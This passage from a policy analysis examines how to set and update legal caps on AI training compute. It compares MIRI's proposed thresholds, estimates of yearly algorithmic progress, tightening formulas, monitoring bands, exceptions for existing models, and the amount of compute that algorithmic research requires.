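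| Leading models of late 2026 (Sacks) | 10^27 | 1,000 times over | 100 times over | At the limit |

By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed a training run twice the size of Grok 4's that summer. If Sacks is right, the leading companies' largest runs have since reached roughly 10^27 FLOP, which is the highest cap anyone has proposed.

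Training runs at these levels also differ in cost. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about ten million dollars and a run of 10^27 FLOP about a billion.

### MIRI's reasons for a low cap

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of 10^24 FLOP. The group settles for a limit on compute because tests may reveal a dangerous ability only after it is too late to contain the model. Ideally the limit would allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, but nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, or even an AI that can do AI research on its own.

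Scaling laws don't settle it. They predict a model's loss, and someone would still have to work out which loss corresponds to which dangerous ability. They also assume that algorithms and the quality of data stay fixed, while at present both are improving quickly. MIRI admits that its number is a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts. It makes a second bet about the monitoring threshold, that 10^22 FLOP will be too little even with methods that researchers discover illegally afterwards. (The treaty would restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs.)

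Algorithms will also improve before any agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagines happening one to two years after its proposal. It cites research finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and it believes recent progress has been much faster. Even at the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when the agreement starts would match one that took between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, when MIRI was writing. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall inside that range, so a 10^24 cap would allow models roughly equal to them by the time it began, even though it is below the compute used to train them.

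The last reason is how strong models already are. MIRI doesn't think current frontier models are dangerous in the sense that matters for the treaty, but it thinks they may be close. AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there are anecdotes of AI speeding up AI development inside the companies. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the driver should brake hard.

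Uncertainty about where the danger starts is a good reason for a cap, but it doesn't determine the level, since it would support 10^23 FLOP just as well as 10^24. The level seems to come from experience. Scher and colleagues write that the performance of existing models indicates how much compute appears safe, at least with the algorithms of mid-2025. That is a sensible way to find an acceptable level, but it provides very little evidence about where the danger starts, which could be at ten times as much compute or ten thousand times as much.

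The right level also depends on what the cap is for. MIRI points out that someone worried about jobs might want it so low that nobody ever trains a better model than those already in use, since even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI wants only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, but it still sets its cap below the frontier because it can't tell how far above the frontier AI would become that dangerous.

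### The case for a cap near the frontier

MIRI concedes that setting the cap too low would give up a huge amount of value. Its proposed cap would forbid training a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3, even for purposes that nobody considers dangerous, unless the treaty's technical body granted an exception.

A low cap also restricts far more developers. Start-ups and well-funded university groups can afford a million-dollar training run, but very few companies can afford a billion-dollar one. Smaller runs are also harder to detect. MIRI acknowledges that 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 run, but decided to give the difference little weight. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect enforcement to cost more as the threshold falls, because more people would be able to break the rule.

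When MIRI posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that a designer should start with what governments can enforce. The reader thought 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours, might be enough for a superintelligence. Nobody could enforce a limit that low in practice, so the plan can't depend on one. Enforceability therefore limits how far caution can lower the cap, though this doesn't show that 10^24 FLOP is too low.

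Another reader pointed out that MIRI's cap is below the thresholds of 10^25 in European law and 10^26 in California's, so opponents could say that current law doesn't even treat models trained at the cap as frontier models. The reader suspected that those thresholds were chosen for political feasibility rather than through an analysis of safety, and wanted MIRI's proposal to succeed anyway. The political problem may be worse than this comparison suggests, because crossing the legal thresholds only triggers additional requirements, while a cap prohibits training above it.

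Scher and colleagues have precedents for limits below what the parties already possess. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads. But governments owned those ships and warheads, whereas private companies own most of the large AI models, make money from them, and would lobby against such a limit.

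Experts also have no agreed number for a legislature to adopt. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the second half of 2024. They generally agreed that several kinds of threshold should exist for different purposes, and that multiple stakeholders should set them. They were divided on the role of training compute and on how to set the thresholds.

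The best argument for starting with a low cap is that a government can raise it if it proves too low, having lost some years of useful products, whereas if a cap at the frontier is too high, people find out from a dangerous model. This argument holds only if someone really would raise the cap when the evidence allowed it.

### The safety margin

The safety margin is the gap between the cap and the level at which the designer thinks danger begins. It has to cover the algorithmic progress that happens before the rule takes effect, and the chance that the estimate is wrong. A simple way to calculate it is:

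cap = estimated dangerous level ÷ (yearly algorithmic gain ^ years of delay × error factor)

Suppose a government thinks danger begins at 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, but that this estimate could be ten times too high. It also expects to take two years to pass a law. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the cap comes to 10^27 ÷ (3² × 10), or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate could be a hundred times too high, the cap falls to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Two people who agree about the danger and about algorithms could therefore set caps ten times apart because one of them trusts the estimate less.

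Testing existing models can reduce the error factor, though probably not by much. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using a broad set of capability tests to help an expert panel adjust the threshold. They want a substantial margin until the science of testing improves, and point out that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of. The margin should arguably be even wider, to allow for reasoning at run time.

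### A monitored band below the cap

Most of the proposals would supervise training in a band below the cap. In Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, the band runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. Before a run in the band starts, the responsible government must submit all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must give written approval, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

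This is a heavy burden for runs that cost as little as ten thousand dollars. In return, inspectors learn what models of moderate size can do and whether people are finding better algorithms despite the research ban. They need both pieces of information to tell whether the cap is still at the right level.

The bottom of the band has to be high enough that nobody enters it by accident. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes sixteen H100s about a week, and in 2025 sixteen H100s cost around $500,000, so hobbyists are unlikely to reach it. The same chips would have to run continuously for two years to reach the cap.

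A wider band gives more warning. MIRI's band covers a factor of 100, as do those in the two proposals with a cap of 10^27. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that first appears at the cap takes a little over four years to reach the bottom of the band, below which developers can train without supervision. If it falls tenfold a year, this takes two years. A designer who expects fast progress should start monitoring further below the cap, though this means inspecting many more harmless runs.

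### Models already above the cap

Any cap below the frontier has to deal with the larger models that people already use. Scher and colleagues would let them stay in use. Many have open weights, so there is no feasible way to stop people running copies they have downloaded. Developers could still improve these models a lot by training them further, so the treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on any training of a model that existed before the agreement. For a model the size of GPT-4, that is about half a percent of the original training compute.

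The treaty applies this limit to "any post-training run", which leaves unclear whether the compute from several runs on the same model is counted together. A developer could try ten runs just under the limit, but each would fall within the monitored band, so inspectors could refuse the second. Runs that were each below 10^22 would escape even that check unless the rule counted their compute together.

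Letting old models stay in use favours the companies that own them, because newcomers could not legally build anything as large. It also gives companies a reason to finish big runs before the cap begins. MIRI's definitions probably limit this rush, since a half-trained model seems to count as an existing one and could be trained with only another 10^23 FLOP.

A cap that counts compute across a model's whole lineage needs an explicit exception for old models. Otherwise it would prohibit even slight fine-tuning of GPT-4 after the starting date, along with much other ordinary work that it isn't meant to stop. But if the exception is unlimited, developers could keep improving the largest models indefinitely.

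### The running example

From 1 January 2027, the illustrative cap forbids training a new model with more than 10^25 FLOP over its lineage. Models that exist on that date stay legal. The remaining numbers follow MIRI's proportions. Monitoring starts at 10^23 FLOP, and a developer may use up to 10^24 FLOP in total to train an existing model further or distil it into a smaller one. Compute used on the existing model before the starting date doesn't count towards that total.

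The cap would stop a company from repeating the training runs for GPT-4 or Grok 4, which used two and fifty times as much compute as the cap allows. New models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 or gpt-oss-120B would remain legal. In Europe, the cap would ban every new model trained with enough compute for the law to presume systemic risk. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach the cap for one model in about three days.

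Algorithmic progress since 2023 already limits what this cap achieves. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, matching GPT-4 in January 2027 would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of the cap. Matching Grok 4 would take about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the cap. At the same rate of progress, an unchanged cap would allow a new model as capable as Grok 4 by early 2029.

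## Writing the rule that moves the line

How fast a cap must fall depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the threefold yearly rate used so far may well be wrong. Published estimates of how much less compute a given ability needs each year range from no reduction to a sixtyfold reduction. With no reduction, the cap never needs to move, but with a sixtyfold reduction each year, it would have to drop within three years to the amount of computing a single H100 can do overnight.

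### Three rates of change

Better algorithms, cheaper hardware and bigger training runs all arrive together, and it is easy to adjust a cap for the wrong one.

Let g be the yearly factor by which algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed to reach a given ability. If g is 3, a model that needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train this year will need 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after.

Those operations get cheaper as hardware price-performance improves. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use an earlier forecast's figure of 1.65x a year for the growth in chip efficiency. That is a rate per chip, so it would overstate the saving if chips also got more expensive. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, allows a rough check. It estimated that hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of training a model of a given ability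 about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. It also estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight to nine months, which is a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year. Dividing the fourfold rate by that factor leaves 1.4 to 1.6 for hardware, so about 1.5 times a year seems a fair working figure.

The largest training runs grow much faster, by about 5x a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Part of this growth comes from better chips, but most comes from spending more. If chips improve by 1.65x a year, companies have to get the remaining factor of about three by buying more chips and running them for longer.

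*From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms into a single growth rate for "effective compute", which it conservatively puts at about 10x a year. That rate is a sensible way to predict how capable the best models will become if nobody intervenes, but it would be a mistake to lower a cap by the same factor. Better hardware and larger investment affect how many operations companies can buy, and the cap already limits how many they may use. Only better algorithms, represented by g, change how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model.

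### How fast algorithms improve

Early estimates of g were low. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of about 1.7x a year.

For language models, the usual figure of threefold comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They then took a scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its parameters N and its training tokens D, and let better algorithms act as if both N and D were growing:

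loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is time in years, a and b are the yearly rates of improvement, and the researchers fit all the constants to the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two improvements multiply and g = e^(a+b). They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so g is about 2.7, with a corresponding range of 1.8 to 6.3.

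This covers pre-training only, so it leaves out the post-training and run-time reasoning behind much of the recent progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to capture more of it. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

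The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation includes several sizes built to the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The result depends almost entirely on k, which differs across the three Llama generations. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a g of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a g of 20. Including statistical error, g ranges from 1 to 50. The central estimate rose to 9 when the team looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

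The highest figures come from measuring catch-up. For each score on a benchmark index, researchers find the least compute anyone has yet used to reach it and measure how fast that amount falls. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across scores is 16-fold a year, and the weighted average is about 60-fold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that estimates of the yearly reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold. One pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives some support to the high figures. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is a rate of about 40-fold a year.

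| Estimate | What it measures | Central g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models with the best algorithms | 9 | 3–40 |
| Catch-up | Least compute to reach a benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | Mostly 10–100 |

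Catch-up looks like the right measure for a cap, since the worry is that somebody will reach a known ability with fewer operations. But the catch-up figure is probably too high. Newer models get more practice on the popular benchmarks, and many of them reason at length before answering, which moves compute out of training without eliminating it. Some also learn from the output of larger models, but that saving mostly disappears under a cap that counts a model's lineage, because the larger model's compute is included in the total. The pre-training figure is too low. For a lineage cap, a g somewhere between 3 and 20 seems defensible, though a range that wide is hard to write into a statute.

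An industry average may also be the wrong basis for adjusting the cap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress shared by all developers from methods each keeps to itself. Shared progress improved efficiency by only 7.5x over the whole period studied, while the compute developers needed to reach the same ability varied by up to 61x. A cap that is safe for a typical company could therefore be far too loose for the most efficient one.

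### The tightening formula

Suppose a dangerous model takes D operations on the day the cap begins. After t years of algorithmic progress it takes D / g^t. To keep the same safety margin between the cap and the danger, the cap has to fall at the same rate:

cap after t years = starting cap / g^t

For the illustrative cap, which starts at 10^25 FLOP on 1 January 2027, this gives:

| g | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2030 |
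|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The 2030 caps differ by a factor of 8,000, although every row has the same starting number and the same target level of ability.

A designer has to pick one row, and can work out in advance what a wrong choice costs. Measured in the methods of January 2027, the cap really permits

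starting cap × (actual g / assumed g)^t

If the law assumes 3 and the true figure is 6, then by 2030 developers can legally build what would have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027. If the true figure is 16, they can build what would have taken 1.5 × 10^27, which is more than Sacks's estimate for the leading models of 2026. The cap would still look strict, because it would be falling threefold every year. If instead the law assumes 16 and the true figure is 3, by 2030 the cap permits only what 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP could build in 2027, which makes a lot of harmless work illegal.

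As with the starting level, setting later caps too low is safer than setting them too high, because a government can't untrain a model. Barnett classes both algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

If the cap is adjusted once a year, the permitted ability rises by a factor of g before each adjustment. If g is 6, quarterly adjustments reduce that rise to a factor of about 1.6. The other thresholds have to fall with the cap. In the running example, monitoring starts at 10^23 FLOP and a developer may add 10^24 FLOP to an existing model. If g is 6 and only the cap moves, it falls below both numbers by 2030. There would then be no range of permitted training runs left for inspectors to monitor, and an old model could receive twenty times as much further training as a new model could use in total.

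A falling cap also causes a problem under lineage counting. A developer could legally train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2027, but the 2028 cap would forbid anyone to fine-tune it. The simplest fix is to give every legally finished model the allowance that existing models get. It also matters which day's cap applies to a run that lasts for months. If the cap on the first day applies, companies will start early and keep going. Using the cap for the planned final day avoids this, and developers could look it up in a published schedule.

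The formula treats g as constant, and there are reasons to doubt that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, at 2023 levels of compute, to replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer that current language models use. Most of the rest came from better balancing a model's size against its training data. If progress comes in jumps like these, a smooth schedule will be too strict for years and then suddenly far too loose.

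The same paper finds much smaller gains at small scales. At the performance level of a transformer trained with only 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations it tested together gave a gain of about 7.9x. Ho and colleagues (2024) similarly warn that they have no compelling evidence that modern methods let very small models match very large ones. Both are reasons to distrust the bottom right of the schedule. Setting a cap of 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP assumes that the same sixtyfold gain keeps repeating as models shrink by five orders of magnitude, which nobody has observed.

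On the other hand, g could rise. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that help with AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration without more chips or human researchers. They did in 49% of his simulations. If this happened in reality, g would climb year after year and any fixed schedule would fall behind.

The cap can't keep tightening forever. Barnett points out that if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. He thinks governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress, but the formula uses only the rate that actually occurs.

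### What cheaper hardware changes

Hardware prices are not in the formula, but they affect how many people can reach the limit. At MIRI's prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million. With hardware improving by 1.65x a year, the same run would cost about $2.2 million after three years. Under a cap that also tightens threefold a year, the largest legal run in 2030 would cost about $80,000 and would produce a model as capable as the $10 million one.

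Cheaper training can justify extra tightening, because the starting cap already accepted some risk. Suppose each run near the cap has some small chance of producing something dangerous. When ten companies can afford such runs, the total risk may be acceptable. If a thousand can, the risk is perhaps a hundred times larger, and the chance per run has to fall to compensate. It also becomes cheaper to secretly train a legal model further, so a government may want a larger gap between the cap and the dangerous level.

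Dividing the cap by the hardware factor as well isn't a good way to do this, because it makes the largest legal run even cheaper. A designer instead needs to estimate how risk falls as models get smaller and how many developers there will be. Those are judgements about the size of the safety margin, so they belong in a periodic review.

Restricting the supply of chips doesn't remove the problem either. CNAS estimated that actors without access to better hardware could still match leading models two to three years later if better algorithms remained widely available.

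### Letting the line rise slowly

Not everyone wants a cap that falls. The day after Yudkowsky called for a falling ceiling, Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed letting the largest training run grow, but slowly. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOMs a year means growth of 10^0.2, or about 1.58x. The model was the 2°C target for global warming, a single number that people with different policies and motives could agree on. The limit for any year is

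maximum FLOP = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022))

The cap is, by coincidence, exactly 10^25 FLOP in 2027, rising to 4 × 10^25 in 2030 and 10^26 in 2032. Training runs were growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year at the time, so the cap would stretch ten years of growth to twenty-five. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was already above the cap, and OpenAI could not have released it until March 2029.

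Nardo fixed the starting point at 1 January 2022, already more than a year in the past, so that nobody could get a higher cap by dragging out the negotiations. Regulators could build this clever feature into any moving cap. One reader objected that the date would make the target much harder to adopt, because every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029.

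Whether this target loosens or tightens over time depends on a clause in its definition. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* limits a model's "effective training footprint", which includes the compute of any base model. Under the clause, when a major innovation cuts the FLOP needed by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses it rises by the same factor. If g is 3, applying this correction in full cuts the permitted number of actual operations by almost half each year. Without the correction, that number rises by 58% a year, and the permitted ability rises faster because algorithms also improve. The clause covers only "major" innovations, so a long run of small improvements could go uncorrected.

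The table compares these rules for a cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP in January 2027. The last two columns give the compute that would have produced the same ability in January 2027.

| Rule | Cap on 1 January 2030 | Starting-date equivalent if g is 3 | Starting-date equivalent if g is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Growth of 1.58x a year, uncorrected | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 8.6 × 10^27 |
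| Growth of 1.58x a year, corrected for algorithms | 1.5 × 10^24 if g is 3, or 1.8 × 10^23 if g is 6 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Tightening by 3 a year | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Tightening by 6 a year | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |

The usual argument for letting the cap rise is that this limits overhang, the unused potential that builds up behind a restriction. Another of Nardo's readers thought the cap should grow slightly faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Otherwise, hardware would pile up, and anyone who broke the rule could leap far ahead of everyone else. The 1.58x rate is fast enough, since Moore's law comes to about 1.4x a year. A tightening cap falls far short of that, so its supporters have to believe they can stop people from using the spare hardware.

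### Tying the line to the largest model

A legislature could also define its threshold relative to the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold and compare it with a fixed one by forecasting how many models each would cover.

They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1x a year and that 30 to 40% of it would go into training released models. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the actual counts fell inside its 90% intervals. The forecasts of the total number of models above each level are:

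| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2026, median | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10^27 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

These are probably underestimates, because the database behind them includes only notable models. By contrast, a threshold set at a tenth of the training compute of the largest model so far catches a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any trend.

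A regulator that has to read a safety report on every model can staff for a steady fifteen models a year much more easily than for a total that doubles in two years. Kumar and Manning, who were writing about this kind of duty, note that the choice depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier.

The idea has odd effects when used as a cap. If nobody may train a model more than a tenth the size of the largest one, no new model can become the largest, so the cap never moves, and algorithmic progress weakens it as it would any fixed number. If developers may instead go up to twice the size of the largest model, each run at the limit doubles the limit. Four successive doublings within a year would mean sixteenfold growth, about three times the present yearly factor. A company that broke the law, or one in a country outside the agreement,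 could raise the cap for everybody. The legislature could add a maximum yearly increase, but that maximum would then determine how fast the cap rises, and the rule would amount to Nardo's.

For a cap, the forecast is more useful as an estimate of how many models the cap would block. The medians imply that developers would otherwise release roughly 90 notable models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 2028. The illustrative cap would forbid all of them, so every company developing one would have a reason to lobby.

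### Waiting for a safety milestone

A line that follows a growth target or is tied to the frontier rises whether or not anyone has learned to make AI safer. One of Nardo's readers disliked this and preferred a moratorium until people had made measurable progress in understanding AI systems. The reader remarked that climate targets don't include a fixed temperature increase per decade.

A milestone rule would keep the cap low, and lower it further as algorithms improve, until developers or researchers pass a stated test. For example, the law might require independent auditors to find deliberately hidden behaviour in nine out of ten models trained near the cap, without knowing which models contain it. Passing would raise the cap by a fixed factor, say three, and the next increase would require passing a harder test. OpenAI's perplexity proposal has a similar structure, though its limits aren't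 measured in FLOP.

The milestone rule is the only one that connects the level of the cap to the reason for having it. It also gives companies a motive to pay for safety research, which a schedule doesn't. But passing a test at 10^25 FLOP is weak evidence about models trained with three times as much compute, and the test gives no basis for raising the cap by a factor of three rather than two or ten. The milestone also has to be specific enough that a company can't plausibly claim to have met it when it hasn't, and people have to choose it before they know which safety problems will matter. If they choose badly, the cap either rises when it shouldn't or stays down after the danger has passed.

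### Who moves it

Laws often leave out a mechanism for updating their rules. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for a Californian working group on AI policy, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They point out that the final draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation.

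They see three obstacles: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch its powers, and agencies may lack the expertise. Their remedies include scheduling reviews at predictable intervals, naming and properly funding whoever makes the updates, listing the evidence that must be considered, and defining in a purpose clause what future updates may and may not do.

A formula in the statute removes the first two obstacles. Developers can look up the cap for any date, no official has discretion, and opponents have to change the law to stop it. But the formula can't adjust to a breakthrough, and an error in g compounds every year. An agency can adjust, but only if it knows about the breakthrough, and CNAS noted in 2024 that some leading laboratories had begun to withhold information about their most advanced models. Annual review alone is too slow, because if g is 6,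 the permitted ability grows sixfold between reports.

The law can also replace the guess about g with a measurement. Some of Nardo's readers suggested tracking algorithmic progress the way economists track inflation, with a basket of benchmarks, and adjusting a compute limit by the result. The agency would choose a reference level of ability and measure each year the least compute anyone needs to reach it, much as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet. If the figure fell from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the cap would drop fivefold. This works only if companies disclose their methods, even though doing so would provide evidence for tightening their own limit. The reader who first proposed the basket also noted that it would push developers toward new kinds of task it didn't yet cover.

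A combination of a fixed schedule and agency discretion seems best. In the running example, the statute could automatically divide the cap and its companion thresholds by 3 every year, in quarterly steps. An agency could tighten them faster if its measurements justified doing so, up to a stated maximum such as a factor of 20 per year. It could not slow the schedule or raise the cap without a new vote in the legislature. The purpose clause would set the goal that no legal model should be more capable than one trained with 10^25 FLOP using the methods of January 2027. Threefold is a reasonable default because it is close to the best-supported estimate of annual algorithmic progress and is probably below the true rate, since it leaves out post-training.

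In the European Union, the Commission has to change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the AI Act gives no automatic formula for updating the threshold, which hasn't changed since the Act became law in 2024. The paper also reports that one group has advised the EU to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. Raising it is understandable when the threshold only triggers regulatory duties, since more and more models cross it and somebody has to process them. A cap that could be changed under the same power would face the same advice.

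The longest experience with a moving compute limit comes from American export controls. In the 1990s, companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. In 1996 the limit was 7,000 million theoretical operations per second. The government had raised it to 85,000 by 2001 and raised it again to 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years, or more than 70% a year. Ordinary commercial machines kept overtaking the limit, and manufacturers could fairly say that it cost them sales without denying anybody a computer. In 1997 Congress required the president to justify each increase and wait before it took effect, but the increases continued.

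A training cap would face the same argument every time chips got cheaper. The comparison isn't exact, because the export limit applied to machine speed, which improves regardless of the law, whereas models trained with a given number of FLOP become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Governments can also tighten limits when they want to, as the United States did when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and added further restrictions a year later. But those restrictions partly burdened a rival, while a domestic cap would burden the government's own companies.

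### Signs that the rule is failing

Late updates are the easiest failure to see. A six-month delay makes the cap about 2.4 times looser than intended if g is 6, and four times looser if g is 16. An agency that keeps missing its dates or extending a consultation is in effect raising the cap. It can catch up by lowering the number further, but any models developers trained in the meantime stay legal and may already be on the internet.

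A government under pressure to loosen the cap may do so without changing the headline figure, by freezing the schedule "temporarily" for a year, leaving synthetic data out of the count or widening an exemption. The agency can check for this by testing the best legal models each year against a reference model from the starting date. If the legal models keep getting better, the cap has loosened in practice.

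Disputes over g will be the hardest to settle, because both sides can cite respectable research. A company could cite the bottom of the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where g is 1, and argue that no tightening is justified. A campaigner could cite the top of the range Barnett reports, where g is 60. Tadepalli finds that estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude, and that this input matters more in his model than all the others combined. The law therefore has to name the measurement method before anyone knows the result, and say which figure applies while experts disagree. If the default is to wait for agreement, those who want a looser cap can delay tightening by prolonging the dispute.

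## Estimating how much a cap would slow progress

A cap is worth having only if it delays dangerous AI for long enough to matter. The simplest estimate of the delay uses g, the yearly factor by which better algorithms cut the compute a given ability needs. Take a model that needs 10^27 FLOP in January 2027, and suppose the illustrative cap stays at 10^25. The model becomes legal once algorithms have improved a hundredfold:

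delay in years = ln(compute needed today / cap) / ln(g)

The delay is 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6 and 1.7 years if g is 16. If the cap tightens as fast as algorithms improve, the model never becomes legal, but the cap eventually falls too low to enforce. MIRI's lower limit for monitoring, 10^22 FLOP, is a reasonable guess at that level. The cap reaches it in 6.3 years if g is 3 and 3.9 years if g is 6.

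Both calculations assume that the cap doesn't affect g. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. A cap that slowed this research enough to bring g down from 6 to 3 would stay enforceable for more than two years longer.

### Experiments that fit under a cap

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute algorithmic research has needed. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each innovation, he went back to the original paper and added up the compute of every model trained for it, including those trained for ablations, in which researchers remove or revert one component to see how much it contributed. He also calculated the combined speed of the chips.

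The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in eleven hours at its rated speed. The entry that used the most compute, a method for training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. Nine of the 36 entries needed almost no compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a full model to check the result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing one of them took chips with the combined speed of nearly 500 H100s.

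Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. His caps are stricter than the illustrative one, because they limit everything a researcher or company computes in a given period, for example 10^21 FLOP a month, or else the hardware it may own. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His catalogue gives these counts for different budgets:

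| Budget for one innovation's experiments (FLOP) | Innovations within budget, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 |
| 10^21 | 18 |
| 10^22 | 24 |
| 10^23 | 29 |
| 10^24 | 36 |

A cap on single runs would have had even less effect. The published experiments for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of what the illustrative cap allows for a single run.

These totals include many older innovations that needed little compute, and the newer ones needed far more. Excluding those that needed almost none, the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. A budget of 10^21 FLOP would have ruled out all eight innovations from 2024, and a budget of 10^22 would have ruled out seven. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take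 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s by 2028, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. The hardware result is weaker because he found chip details for only 23 of the 36 innovations, none of them from 2024.

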